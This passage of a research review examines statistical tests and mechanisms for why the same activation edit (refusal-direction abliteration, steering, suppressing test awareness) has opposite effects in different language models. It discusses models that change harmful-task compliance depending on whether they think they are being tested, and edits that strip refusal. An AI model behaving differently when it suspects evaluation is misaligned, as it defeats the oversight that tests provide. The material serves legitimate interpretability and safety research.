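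Aamir and Bin Adil conclude instead that the ablation has an effect in Qwen and none in Llama. Hudson and Shojaie show that no one can test such a claim directly, because data can never distinguish an effect of exactly zero from a tiny one. They suggest testing whether one effect is many times as large as the other, ignoring their signs. The capitulation data can't establish that one effect is even twice as large as the other, since the larger effect minus twice the smaller is 4.8 − 2 × 1.4 = 2.0 points, with a standard error of 3.9.

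One can also test whether the effect is larger than d in Qwen and smaller than d in Llama. To call Llama's effect negligible at the 5 percent level, its 90 percent interval, −1.5 to +4.3 points, must lie between −d and d, so d must be at least 4.3. To show that Qwen's fall is larger than d, d must be below 1.8. No value of d meets both conditions, so these data support only the claim that the effects differ.

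**Suppressed test awareness.** Abdelnabi and Salem report percentages without intervals, so the standard errors have to come from the number of tasks, about 150. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of tasks carried out before and after the edit, and the two sets of replies are independent, then

s = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/150 + p₂(1 − p₂)/150)

On the real tasks, QwQ's share fell from 36.2 to 28.8 percent. With s = 5.4 points, the z-score is −1.37, which isn't enough to establish a reversal. On the hypothetical tasks, the share fell by 16.7 points and the z-score is −3.02, which is strong evidence of a reversal. The 150 tasks may resemble one another, but this second result would remain significant even if they were equivalent to only 45 independent tasks.

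Neither comparison between the third model, Distill-Qwen, and Qwen3 establishes a reversal, because Distill-Qwen's z-scores are only −0.73 on the real tasks and −1.22 on the hypothetical ones.

### What paired data would add

Abdelnabi and Salem gave each model the same tasks before and after the edit, so treating the replies as independent wastes information. A paired test uses only the tasks on which the outcome changed. If the model stopped carrying out b tasks and started carrying out c others, then

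z = (c − b) / √(b + c)

QwQ carried out about 11 fewer real tasks after the edit, so b − c is about 11. If it stopped carrying out 20 tasks and started carrying out 9 others, z is −2.0 and the real tasks also show a reversal. If it stopped carrying out 40 and started carrying out 29 others, z is −1.3 and the real tasks don't show one. The percentages are the same in both cases, so only the task-by-task results can determine whether there is a reversal.

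Aamir and Bin Adil do report paired counts for their comparison of plain and emotional objections, which involves no edit. In Qwen2.5-7B the counts are 49 and 15, which gives z = 34/√64 = 4.25 in favour of the plain objection. In Llama-3.1-8B they are 19 and 45, which gives z = −3.25. The smaller squared z is 10.6, so this is a clear reversal.

Aamir and Bin Adil also say that pairing can reveal a difference that overall rates hide. In Qwen2.5-14B, the overall rates for the two objections were 19.5 and 18.8 percent, but the paired counts were 33 and 10. Pairing can't explain this, because it makes the standard error more accurate without changing the estimated difference. If both calculations used the same 339 questions and the same outcome, the overall rates would differ by (33 − 10)/339, or 6.8 points, not 0.7. The overall rates probably also included withdrawn answers, while the paired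 counts included only switches to a wrong answer.

### What a significant reversal means

A significant result shows that the two measured effects have opposite signs, but it doesn't show that the models are the reason. Slough and Tyson divide the difference between two studies' estimates into three parts: random error, a real difference between the settings, and a difference caused by how the studies were designed. The test accounts only for random error. The remaining difference can be attributed to the settings only if the studies are harmonized, meaning they make the same comparison and measure the outcome the same way. Two trials that give different doses of a drug, for example, are not harmonized.

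For edits, the settings are the models and the dose is the strength of the edit. Fafuła's two models may have received different doses. This is a more serious problem for Gemma's −0.008 than for Qwen's +0.109, because a small change in the design can change the sign of an effect near zero.

Slough and Tyson prove that adding unharmonized studies never shrinks the range of cases in which differences in design alone produce different signs. Ten unharmonized replications of an edit in ten models could therefore be less informative about reversals than two harmonized ones.

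### Averages over many models

With more than two models, researchers often report a random-effects average, calculated under the assumption that each model's true effect is drawn from a population of effects with some mean and spread. This average can be significantly positive even when at least one individual effect is significantly negative. Zhao and colleagues describe two collections of education studies where this happened, one on replacing the long summer holiday with shorter breaks and one on teaching through writing tasks.

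In an invented example, an edit changes a behaviour by −2, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 12 points in six models, and each estimate has a standard error of 1. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is also about 5, nearly all of it real variation between models. The standard error of the mean is 5/√6 = 2.04, so the 95 percent interval is 5 ± 1.96 × 2.04, or 1.0 to 9.0. By this usual calculation, the average is clearly positive.

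If an edit's effects across the population of models follow a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 5, zero is one standard deviation below the mean, so the edit reduces the behaviour in about 16 percent of models. A larger study would estimate the mean more precisely but would not change that percentage.

A prediction interval includes this variation. It estimates the range in which the effect in one new model from the same population would fall:

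5 ± 1.96 × √(5² + 2.04²) = 5 ± 10.6, or −5.6 to 15.6

The 5² term represents the variation between models, and the 2.04² term represents the uncertainty about the mean. A paper that claims an edit generalizes should report this interval, because a reader with a new model wants to know how the edit will affect that model, not its average effect across models.

Both intervals are too narrow because they assume that the spread is known, and six models are too few to estimate it well. Using the t distribution to account for this widens the interval for the mean to −0.2 to 10.2 and the prediction interval to −8.9 to 18.9. The interval for the mean then includes zero, so even the sign of the average is slightly uncertain.

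### Counting the models with each sign

One can also ask how many of the tested models have a positive effect, and Egami and Hartman recommend the partial conjunction test for this. The test starts with a one-sided p-value for a positive effect in each of the K models, sorted from smallest to largest. The p-value for testing whether at least r models have a positive effect is the r-th smallest of these multiplied by K − r + 1, or the result for r − 1 if that is larger.

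| Claim in the invented example | p-value of that model | Multiplier | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 6 effects are positive | below 0.0001 | 4 | below 0.0001 |
| At least 4 | 0.0013 | 3 | 0.004 |
| At least 5 | 0.023 | 2 | 0.046 |
| All 6 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.98 |

The data support a positive effect in at least five of the six models. The test remains valid when all the models answer the same prompts, and researchers can report every row without further correction. But the test covers only the tested models. Egami and Hartman extend the sign to another model by assuming that its effect lies between the smallest and largest effects among those tested.

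It is harder to determine whether the sixth effect is really negative. By itself, an estimate of −2 with a standard error of 1 has a one-sided p-value of 0.023. But six models give six opportunities for a negative estimate to arise by chance, and multiplying the p-value by six to correct for this gives 0.14. The Gail–Simon test for more than two models gives a similar answer. It adds up the squared z-scores of the negative and positive estimates separately, then compares the smaller sum with a higher threshold. Here the smaller sum is 4, below the threshold of 7.48 for six models.

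Zhao and colleagues argue that such corrections are too strict when most of the effects are clearly positive, because a model with a large positive effect is very unlikely to show a negative one by chance. They propose keeping only the p-values below a cutoff such as 0.5, dividing them by the cutoff, and correcting for the number that remain. In the example only one remains, and 0.023/0.5 gives 0.046, just low enough to claim a reversal. Since the choice of method decides the result, researchers should choose the method and the cutoff before seeing the data.

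*Simultaneous directional inference* (Heller and Solari, 2023) builds on this approach to calculate the minimum numbers of positive and negative effects. The guarantee covers every subset of the models at once, so a researcher could look at the results, decide to examine only the Qwen models, and still report valid minimums for them. However, the method requires independent estimates, and estimates from models that answered the same prompts may not be independent.

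### Many outcomes

Testing for side effects creates many more chances to find a false reversal. Suppose an edit has no effect in one model on any of the 67 behaviours that Ong and colleagues studied, but increases all of them in another. If the increases are large enough to detect, the Gail–Simon test would produce false reversals for about 5 percent of the behaviours, or three or four of them.

The simplest correction for multiple tests is Bonferroni's, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 67 outcomes, both z-scores would have to exceed about 3.2 instead of 1.645. The confidence reversal easily meets this threshold, although it was exploratory. Abdelnabi and Salem's three models form three pairs, which two versions of the tasks and two edits turn into 12 possible comparisons. Multiplying the p-value for QwQ and Qwen3 on the hypothetical tasks by 12 gives 0.016,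 so that reversal also remains significant.

### Clustered data

All these tests depend on correct standard errors, and counting related replies as independent makes the standard errors too small. We learn less from five replies to one prompt than from one reply to each of five prompts. The usual solution is to resample whole clusters, such as a prompt and all its replies. Aamir and Bin Adil resample questions, and Fafuła resamples weeks, because news about the market can affect every bet in a week.

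Treating decisions as independent when they are not can make the standard error much too small. The standard error of Gemma's increase in bets on a rise is 1.9 points, but it would be at most 0.96 points if all 5,400 decisions per model were independent. For this outcome, the decisions therefore provide no more information than about 1,400 independent ones.

With only 18 weeks, it also helps to look at each week separately. Fafuła found that abliteration increased bets on a rise in 16 of the 18 weeks in each family. If an increase and a decrease were equally likely each week, the chance of 16 or more increases in a given family would be about 0.0007. Fafuła doesn't give the same count for confidence but has released all the decisions, so anyone could compute it.

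Observations that share a wording can also form a cluster. The effect of emotional objections in Llama-3.2-1B was significant in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* even after a Bonferroni correction, but it disappeared with more wordings. If each kind of objection has only one wording, even hundreds of questions can't show how a result varies between wordings.

If the claim is about the recipe rather than one fitted edit, each refitted version is also a cluster, and Fafuła has only one per model. If Gemma's effect varied between refits with a standard deviation of 0.005, the standard error of the recipe's average effect would be √(0.00102² + 0.005²) = 0.0051. The z-score would go from −7.84 to −1.6, which is too weak to support a reversal.

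## Why the same edit can reverse inside a different network

If a reversal is statistically clear and survives the measurement checks, the two networks must respond differently to the edit. Nobody has yet traced a reversal between two models to its cause. But researchers have found several mechanisms that could produce one, and anyone with the models' weights can run experiments to tell these mechanisms apart.

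### Overlapping directions

The edited direction may overlap with a direction that the model uses for something else. Suppose a model's stated confidence rises with w·h, which measures how far its activation h extends along some direction w. Since ablating r̂ subtracts (r̂·h) r̂ from h, it changes w·h by

−(r̂·h)(r̂·w)

Suppose the refusal component r̂·h is 2 in two models. Ablation sets it to zero in both, so both refuse less, but it also changes their confidence, w·h, by −2 × (r̂·w). If r̂·w is +0.3 in the first model, w·h changes by −0.6 and the model becomes less confident. If r̂·w is −0.3 in the second, w·h changes by +0.6 and the model becomes more confident.

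The sign of r̂·h matters just as much. If r̂·w is +0.3 in both models but r̂·h is 2 in one and −2 in the other, the changes are again −0.6 and +0.6. This could explain the confidence reversal, because the forecasting prompts contain nothing harmful, so their activations may be positive or negative along the refusal direction.

Fafuła proposes a check of this kind, projecting each model's refusal direction onto an axis from caution to optimism, but leaves it to future work. For confidence, one could find w in each unedited model by predicting its stated confidence from its activations just before it writes the number. The formula should then give a decrease in Gemma and an increase in Qwen. Random guessing would get both signs right one time in four, so the check should cover other outcomes too. For example, abliteration made both models bet on a rise more often, so the formula should give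 an increase in both when w is a direction for optimism.

A stronger test would be to subtract from r̂ the part that lies along w, rescale the remainder to length 1, and ablate that instead. If overlap causes the change in confidence, the new edit should still reduce refusal but leave confidence almost unchanged.

Li and colleagues ran a similar test on their trait vectors, whose effect on jailbreaks tracked their overlap with the refusal direction in five of six models. They removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction and steered with the rest. The effect on jailbreaks shrank by only 11 to 25 percent on average, depending on the model, though it should have nearly disappeared if overlap were the whole explanation. In Qwen2.5-14B, for one type of attack, the average change in the success rate fell from 20.6 to 17.4 percentage points.

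Refusal may depend on more than one direction, or later layers may recreate the part that the edit removed. Vectors pointing against refusal may also tend to share some other property that causes most of the side effect. In any case, overlap with a single refusal direction causes some of the side effect, but probably less than half.

The strength of the relationship also differed between models. According to the fitted lines, lowering the overlap by 0.1 would raise the jailbreak success rate by about 4 points per unit of steering strength in Llama 2 7B and by about 19 points in Qwen2.5-32B. But the lines sloped the same way in all five models, so a trait would have opposite effects in two models only if its overlap with refusal were positive in one and negative in the other.

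Ong and colleagues found much less support for the idea that overlap predicts side effects. The cosine between two behaviours' steering directions explained at most 19 percent of the variation in side effects, and the best of several corrected versions explained 23 percent. The cosine with the refusal direction barely predicted effects on refusal, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.24 in three versions of the test on Gemma-3-4B. But the two studies measured different things, because Ong and colleagues used ordinary and borderline requests, not jailbreaks.

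The cosine between two steering directions isn't enough to predict how steering one behaviour will affect the other. Steering Gemma-3-4B toward thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more, but steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. In the same study, the two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26 percent of the pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other. The cosine is the same in both orders, so for these pairs it must get the sign of one effect wrong.

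The formula above doesn't have this problem because w is the direction along which the model reads the outcome, which can differ from the direction that best produces it. Ong and colleagues made forecasts in much the same way. They fitted a linear map to predict how a change at the steered layer would look four or five layers later, then took the dot product of that predicted change with a direction that detects the other behaviour there. They derived both the map and the direction from unsteered text.

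For the 10 percent of side effects it predicted to be largest, this method got the sign right 68 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always guessing the more common sign. It got 90 to 97 percent right among effects that really were large, but it identified only about a fifth of those as large. The ordinary cosine predicted signs nearly as well (66 to 75 percent), and the difference could be due to chance.

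This is fairly good evidence that geometry helps determine the sign of a side effect within one model. Geometry is less useful for predicting a reversal, because the predicted sign has to be right in both models. With 78 percent accuracy in one model and 71 percent in the other, both predictions would be right only about 55 percent of the time if the errors were independent.

### Curved responses

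Two models can also respond to an edit in the same way at first and then diverge as it gets stronger. Suppose an edit of strength α changes an outcome by

2pα − α²

where p differs between models. The first term could be the edit's specific effect, and the second could be general damage, which grows slowly at first and then quickly. At a strength of 3, a model with p = 5 changes by 30 − 9 = +21, and a model with p = 1 changes by 6 − 9 = −3.

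In the second model, the outcome rises until the strength reaches 1, returns to its starting value at a strength of 2, and is below that value at higher strengths. Testing both models at a strength of 1 would have shown increases of 9 in the first and 1 in the second, with no reversal. If this explanation is right, the effects should have the same sign when the edit is weak enough, which a plot of effect against strength would show.

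Yang and colleagues found in two Gemma models that the intended effect and the side effects both generally grow as steering gets stronger. The strength at which the text begins to degenerate also differs widely between models. Ong and colleagues measured this limit for each direction they steered with. On their scale, which adjusts for the size of the activations, it was between 0.008 and 0.06 in Gemma-3-4B and between 0.3 and 0.8 in Qwen2.5-7B. A strength of 0.3 would be acceptable for every direction in Qwen and at least five times too strong for every direction in Gemma.

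Below these limits, the curves were mostly gentle. A straight line was a significantly poor fit for 12 to 23 percent of the groups of prompts, compared with the 5 percent expected by chance, but allowing a curve typically explained only another 6 to 8 percent of the variation. However, Ong and colleagues tested only side effects with a significant average slope. A behaviour that increases by the same amount whether one adds or subtracts a direction has an average slope of zero, so the test would have excluded it. The data may therefore contain strongly curved responses that these figures leave out.

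That omitted pattern resembles what happened in Qwen3, where suppressing and promoting test awareness both raised harmful compliance. If QwQ and Qwen3 both received the largest strengths that Abdelnabi and Salem allowed, −0.35 and 0.07, the following curves reproduce the changes on the hypothetical tasks, in percentage points, to within about 0.1:

- QwQ: 193α + 414α²
- Qwen3: 41α + 367α²

The curves bend by similar amounts and differ mainly in their slope at zero, which shows that the reversal doesn't require the models to treat test awareness in opposite ways. The fit is not evidence that the responses are curved, because a curve with two free parameters can always pass through two points, and the same α may not be comparable between the models.

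Measuring Qwen3 at a strength of −0.1 would help distinguish the curve from a straight line through the result for full suppression. The curve predicts almost no change at that strength, while the line predicts a rise of about 9 points. With 150 tasks, noise could easily hide such a difference, so the experiment would need several hundred.

### Counterweights in later layers

When researchers ablate part of a model, its behaviour often changes less than they expected, as if later parts had compensated for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. If later layers can shrink an edit's effect, they might also reverse it.

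Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most of this apparent repair has a simpler explanation. They asked four models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed only in the fact they asserted. They measured the margin by which each model favoured the right verdict over the wrong one.

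In each of the four models, one or two neurons, which Ahmad and colleagues call the core, had a very large influence on this margin. Replacing the core's activations with those from the opposite statement reduced the margin by 53 to 57 percent.

They describe every edit to a core neuron as a dose. Let a be the neuron's normal activation on a statement, m the midpoint between a and its activation on the opposite statement, and v the value that the researcher sets it to. Then

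λ = (v − m) / (a − m)

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 swaps them.

Setting a neuron to zero can give very different doses in different models. Suppose its activation in one model is 1 on a true statement and −1 on the false version, so m = 0. Zero then gives a dose of 0 on the true statement, which removes the signal. If the activations in another model are 5 and 3, then m = 4, and zero gives a dose of (0 − 4)/(5 − 4) = −4. This reverses the signal and makes it four times as strong, so the ablation adds false information instead of only removing information.

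Ablating a direction carries the same risk, because it also sets a component to zero regardless of its usual values. Siu and colleagues tested a variant that sets the component to an average instead. This should usually come closer to a dose of zero, but not necessarily for every prompt, because the midpoint varies.

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the margin at different doses. For doses between −1 and 1, the contributions were close to a straight line:

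contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the core. The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 directions. It was positive for 16 of these, called relays, which passed the core's signal on, and negative for the other 52, the counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the contributions at two other doses with a typical error of 9 percent of each direction's range.

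A counterweight opposes the core in the unedited model and stops when the core's signal disappears. Suppose the core adds 4 to the margin and a counterweight subtracts 1, for a total of 3. Ablating the core's signal removes both contributions, so the margin falls by 3 rather than 4. The drop is smaller because the counterweight stopped subtracting, which can look as if the network repaired part of the damage even though no new component became active.

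A large enough dose in the opposite direction can even make a counterweight neuron support the right verdict. One neuron's contribution went from −2.1 to +3.9 in Gemma, and another's from −5.7 to +8.7 in Qwen. A study that measured these neurons only after a strong ablation would have assigned them the opposite of their normal role.

Counterweights could reverse a side effect. Suppose an edited component directly adds 2 to some outcome in two models. In the first model, counterweights subtract 1, so the component's total contribution is +1 and ablating it lowers the outcome. In the second, they subtract 3, so the total is −1 and ablating the component raises the outcome.

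Ahmad and colleagues found nothing like the second case, since altering the core reduced the margin in all four models, and by a very similar share. Their experiment is good evidence that counterweights exist in several families, but it covers only one task, one answer token and an intended effect. They also chose the 81 directions for promoting or suppressing words about truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold elsewhere.

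In the weights, the match between what the core writes and what a later direction reads predicts the size of γ fairly well, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. It doesn't predict the sign of γ, so it can't be used to find reversals.

A direct test is to run each edited model while holding the components suspected of counteracting the edit at the values they had in the unedited model. If the side effect then has the same sign in both models, and the signes become opposite again when those components are allowed to change, those components cause the reversal. Holding all later layers fixed would be less informative because it would also block the ordinary paths by which the edit affects the output.

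### Different uses of the same information

Two models may represent the same concept but use it for different purposes. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) studied what information refusal depends on in four models. The main experiment used pairs of similar requests that called for opposite moral judgments. It copied part of the activations from one request into the model's run on the other, then measured how far refusal and moral judgment moved, as a share of how far they moved after copying all of them.

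In OLMo-3-7B, copying 16 directions associated with moral content produced 66 percent of the full effect on judgment but only 24 percent of the effect on refusal. A single direction for harm produced 33 percent of the effect on refusal. So OLMo seems to refuse mainly because a request looks harmful, and most of what it represents about right and wrong seems to have little influence on refusal. The contrast is somewhat uncertain, because it comes from 42 pairs and the interval for the difference between judgment and refusal includes zero.

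In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, the moral directions produced 85 percent of the effect on refusal and 79 percent of the effect on judgment, while harm alone produced 59 percent of the effect on refusal. Qwen2.5-7B fell in between, but there were too few pairs to classify it. In GPT-OSS-20B, refusal also seemed to depend on harm, but Reblitz-Richardson had only correlations for that model.

If refusal and moral judgment share more information in Llama than in OLMo, removing refusal should damage judgment more in Llama, and it did. Ablating the refusal direction lowered Llama's accuracy on moral judgments from 0.75 to 0.60, while ablating random directions left it at about 0.75. In OLMo, ablating the refusal direction lowered accuracy only from 0.75 to 0.73.

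This is direct evidence that the same editing procedure can have a large side effect in one family and almost none in another. It isn't evidence of a reversal, which would require the information lost in the two models to push the outcome in opposite directions.

The models also determined whether to refuse at different depths. Removing harmful content from Llama's activations at layer 16 hardly changed its tendency to refuse, although the same edit worked at earlier layers. It still changed OLMo's tendency to refuse at the corresponding depth. An edit may therefore also have no effect because it comes after the layers that determine refusal, but this wouldn't explain an opposite effect.

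All this assumes that the edit changes information the model later uses. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* proposes a strict standard for that claim, requiring that later steps use the edited value according to its meaning. A change in the final answer isn't enough, because the edit might only have made certain words more likely.

The paper includes an edit that meets this standard. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained to follow a series of moves and write down the current state after each one. The edit changed the model's internal record of the state but not the written text. If the model works from that record, it should apply the next move to the edited state. It did so 80 percent of the time in one system of moves and 91 percent in another, compared with about 2 percent for random edits of the same kind. Changing the next move while keeping the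 edited state changed the model's answer accordingly.

Ordinary steering vectors did worse. When the researchers changed which labels stood for which answers, the unedited models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering didn't reverse. The vectors were partly pushing the models toward particular words, regardless of what the words meant.

Abliteration may have done the same to confidence. It could have changed how certain the models were, or only which digits they tended to write. Asking for the probability that the bet is wrong could help distinguish the two, since a model that becomes more certain should give a lower number. If both this number and the stated confidence rise in Qwen, the edit has probably changed which digits it tends to write rather than its certainty. Fafuła's prompt included this question, but the answers were degenerate, so the experiment needs a better version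 of it.

### One concept, opposite policies

Two models may act differently on the same belief, even if an edit changes that belief in the same way in both. One model that suspects a test might refuse a harmful request because someone is checking its behaviour, while another might comply because nothing real is at stake. Suppressing the suspicion would raise compliance in the first model and lower it in the second. This is the most natural reading of the reversal between Qwen3 and QwQ, and it is close to the one Abdelnabi and Salem give.

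The data on unedited models give this explanation little support. In all three models, passages of reasoning that mentioned a test were less likely to come from replies that complied with the request. In QwQ, 16 percent of the passages that mentioned a test came from compliant replies, compared with 39 percent of those that didn't. The figures were 15 and 46 percent in Qwen3, and 30 and 43 percent in Distill-Qwen. At face value, this would mean that suspicion makes every model more cautious. Abdelnabi and Salem think the requests that led to no mention of a test were less harmful. That is plausible, but if so, we can learn little about any model's policy from the comparison.

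They also separately recorded thoughts that the user is testing the model and thoughts that the scenario isn't real. They trained the edit only on the first kind, but it affected both.

| Effect of suppression | QwQ | Distill-Qwen | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions being tested | 17.7% → 0.8% | 11.7% → 0.9% | 22.9% → 6.2% |
| Reasoning treats the scenario as unreal | 32.0% → 7.3% | 21.5% → 10.0% | 31.0% → 23.1% |
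| Hypothetical harmful tasks carried out | 69.7% → 53.0% | 20.8% → 15.4% | 37.5% → 68.0% |

Suppression removed most thoughts of being tested in all three models. It also removed most thoughts that the scenario was unreal in QwQ and about half of them in Distill-Qwen, but only a quarter in Qwen3. All three models could therefore follow the same policy, in which the thought of being tested makes them cautious and the thought that the scenario is unreal makes them comply. Qwen3 would then have lost mainly its reason for caution, while the other two also lost much of their reason to comply.

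Qwen3 seems to have both halves of this policy, though the evidence is only one transcript for each. Before any edit, it refused one harmful request after remarking that it might be a test. It complied with another, for a made-up celebrity endorsement, after deciding that the text was only a fictional example.

Promoting test awareness in Qwen3 increased thoughts of being tested by 22 points and thoughts that the scenario was unreal by only 11. If this account were right, compliance should probably have fallen, but it rose slightly. Another weakness is that the figures for thoughts and compliance come from different sets of requests. Still, the table is a reason to doubt that the edit changed the same belief in all three models.

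The best test would be to build a separate edit for each kind of thought and apply both edits to all three models. If each edit shifts behavior in the same direction in all three, the models share a policy and the original edit mixed two concepts in different proportions. If suppressing only the thought of being tested still has opposite effects, the models probably have opposite policies.

Researchers could also state the policy in the prompt, telling the models that when they are being tested they should refuse in one version and comply in the other. An edit that changes whether a model believes it is being tested should have opposite effects under the two instructions, in every model that follows them. If the effect is the same under both, the edit is probably changing compliance in some other way.

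A reversal can occur even when two models respond to an edit identically, because the outcome depends on how their answers compare with a reference, such as the correct answer. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) removed a direction associated with minus signs while models solved mathematics problems. On determinants, the edit made minus signs less likely in Llama, whether or not they were correct. It turned 42 of 121 wrong minus signs into plus signs and pushed 131 of 138 correct ones toward plus.

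An edit that changes half of a model's minus signs to plus can raise accuracy in one model and lower it in another. If 80 of every 100 minus signs are wrong in the first model, the edit corrects 40 and spoils 10, a gain of 30. If only 20 are wrong in the second, it corrects 10 and spoils 40, a loss of 30. Recording which sign each model outputs, and not only whether it is correct, would show that the edit did the same thing to both.

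An edit can also have opposite effects on different prompts within one model. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites earlier work in which some concepts were "anti-steerable", meaning that adding their vector had the opposite of the intended effect. If an edit raises an outcome on some prompts and lowers it on others, its average effect can be opposite in two models merely because the proportions of these prompts differ. Researchers should therefore check the effects on individual prompts before looking for a difference between the networks.

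### Which explanations have direct evidence

Only curved responses and opposite policies have been matched to a reversal observed in a study designed to compare models. Both are proposed explanations for the same reversal, and neither has passed a test designed to rule out the other. The evidence for overlap, counterweights and different uses of information is stronger in one respect, because it comes from experiments that changed the models' internals. But none of those experiments produced opposite effects in two models, so these three are only plausible causes of a reversal.

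For the confidence reversal, the overlap check is the best place to start because it requires only the two unedited models and their refusal directions. Weakening the edit is less promising because Gemma's whole effect is only −0.008. If the response is linear, removing a quarter of the refusal component would change Gemma's confidence by about 0.002, roughly twice the standard error of Fafuła's estimate. The test-awareness reversal is much larger, so measuring it at more edit strengths could settle whether a nonlinear response explains it.

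## Choosing models to test and predicting untested ones

Two models in which an edit has opposite effects are enough to refute the claim that it always works in the same direction. Supporting the claim that it usually does requires many more models, and how strongly their agreement supports it depends on how researchers chose them.

### Shared ancestry

According to Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024), the company made Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B by cutting parts out of Llama-3.1-8B. It then trained what was left to match the next-token predictions of Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, a technique called distillation. A study that tests an edit on the two small models and Llama-3.1-8B is therefore testing closely related models, even though they span two generations. If all three respond alike, the most likely reason is that the small models inherited the relevant parts from Llama-3.1-8B.

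The larger Llama 3.2 models, which can process images, are also closely related to the Llama 3.1 text models. Meta built them by adding image-processing parts to those models, and kept the language weights fixed while training the new parts so that the models would handle text as before.

Models with different names can also belong to the same family. DeepSeek's Distill-Qwen and QwQ both start from Qwen2.5, but grouping models by developer would separate them. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025), which uses ancestry to predict how well models perform, lists 143 models in the Qwen2.5-7B family alone, so testing an edit on all of them would still cover only one family. Some are fine-tuned copies, and others are averages of several parent models' weights.

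When the documentation is missing, the weights can still reveal that two models are related. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on the arbitrary order of the neurons in a feed-forward block. Shuffling the neurons along with their weights doesn't change the model's output, so there is no reason for neuron 17 in one model to resemble neuron 17 in a separately trained one. If one model derives from the other, these two neurons usually do resemble each other, because further training doesn't reorder the neurons. The test pairs each neuron with its closest match in the other model and checks whether the paired neurons tend to have the same number.

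Among 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, the test identified all 69 related pairs. One of the related models had been trained from Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens. A second version, which works for models of different shapes, matched each layer of the small Llama 3.2 models to the Llama 3.1 8B layer it came from.

Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if they started from different random weights, even if they trained on the same data or one learned from the other's outputs. Either link could give an edit the same effect in both models, so passing this test doesn't show that the edit's effects in them are independent.

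A little evidence suggests that models from the same developer share sensitivities. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) ranked adjectives by how strongly they affected each model when used in a prompt. The rankings for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o mini had a correlation of 0.44, while correlations between models from different developers were close to zero. The same-developer result comes from one pair of models and concerns prompts rather than edits.

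Linguists have long had the same problem, since Spanish and Italian aren't two independent pieces of evidence about language in general. *Computational Typology* (2025) addresses it with a statistical model that has one component shared by all languages in a family and another for each language. It found that two grammatical features are correlated across families. Within families, the interval for the correlation ran from −0.67 to 0.98, so the data didn't show whether the features are correlated there too. The same kind of statistical model would suit edits, because it separately estimates how much an effect varies between model families and within them.

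A rough calculation shows what shared ancestry costs. Suppose n models come in families of k, and a share ρ of the variation in effects is between families. For estimating the average effect, they are worth about

n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent models. With 12 models in four families of three and ρ = 0.8, that is 12/2.6, or fewer than five.

### Training method alone

Related models are still useful for finding out what an effect depends on, because comparing two models that differ in only one respect shows whether that difference matters. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) did this for training methods in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They used "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a quirk to test whether interpretability methods can find it.

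The three quirks were believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military. The researchers gave each quirk to OLMo2-1B in seven ways. They trained some versions on example conversations, some on documents that described the quirk, and some on pairs of better and worse replies (direct preference optimization, or DPO). For the most realistic version, they added the quirk during the DPO stage of OLMo's original training. For the others, they added it afterwards. They also trained versions of a small Gemma model. They adjusted the training so that versions of the same model with the same quirk showed it about equally often, in most cases within 6 percentage points of the most realistic version.

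They then tried to discover the quirks with four methods. For steering, they averaged the difference in activations between the quirky model and the original, added it while the model answered unrelated prompts, and had a language model guess the quirk from the replies. Another method used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations.

Success at identifying the quirk varied widely between model versions that behaved almost identically. The ranking of training methods depended on the quirk, the interpretability method and the base model, although the realistic version was usually among the hardest to interpret. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1 percent of the time in directly trained models and 16.3 percent of the time in models that had learned it by distillation from a quirky teacher model. The rate for distilled models fell to 5.6 percent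 when the teacher had been trained with DPO.

Shuffling the order of the training data changed the results far less than switching methods did, though the researchers checked this only for the cake quirk, which was hard to detect anyway. Someone who tested three models differing only in data order would have found good agreement and might have called the result robust, but that agreement supports a claim about only one training recipe. The same is true of models that differ only in their random starting point, like the Pythia copies that Trott compared.

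Szablewski and colleagues measured whether methods could detect a quirk in models with about a billion parameters. They didn't measure whether an edit raised or lowered a behaviour, so their results don't show that training method can reverse an edit's effect. But they show that models with the same visible behaviour can differ in the internals that edits act on, which is a good reason to choose test models with different post-training.

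### How much agreement proves

Suppose researchers draw n families at random, independently of one another, and the edit has the same sign in all of them. If a share p of all families reverse, the chance of drawing none of those is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Families tested, all agreeing | Share of families that could still reverse |
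|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

Even if two families agree, most families could still reverse. If all ten tested families agree, the upper limit on the share of families that reverse is 26 percent, but it rises to 39 percent if one of the ten reverses.

Adding the pain direction made all 25 models in *The Pain Axis* express distress. If the models were 25 independent cases, the upper limit on the rate of exceptions, at 95 percent confidence, would be 11 percent. But they come from only five families, and counting each family as one case raises the limit to 45 percent. The higher limit is the relevant one for a model from a sixth family, and even that is optimistic because the five families weren't chosen at random.

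The formula also assumes that every sign is known. A family whose effect might be zero doesn't count as agreeing.

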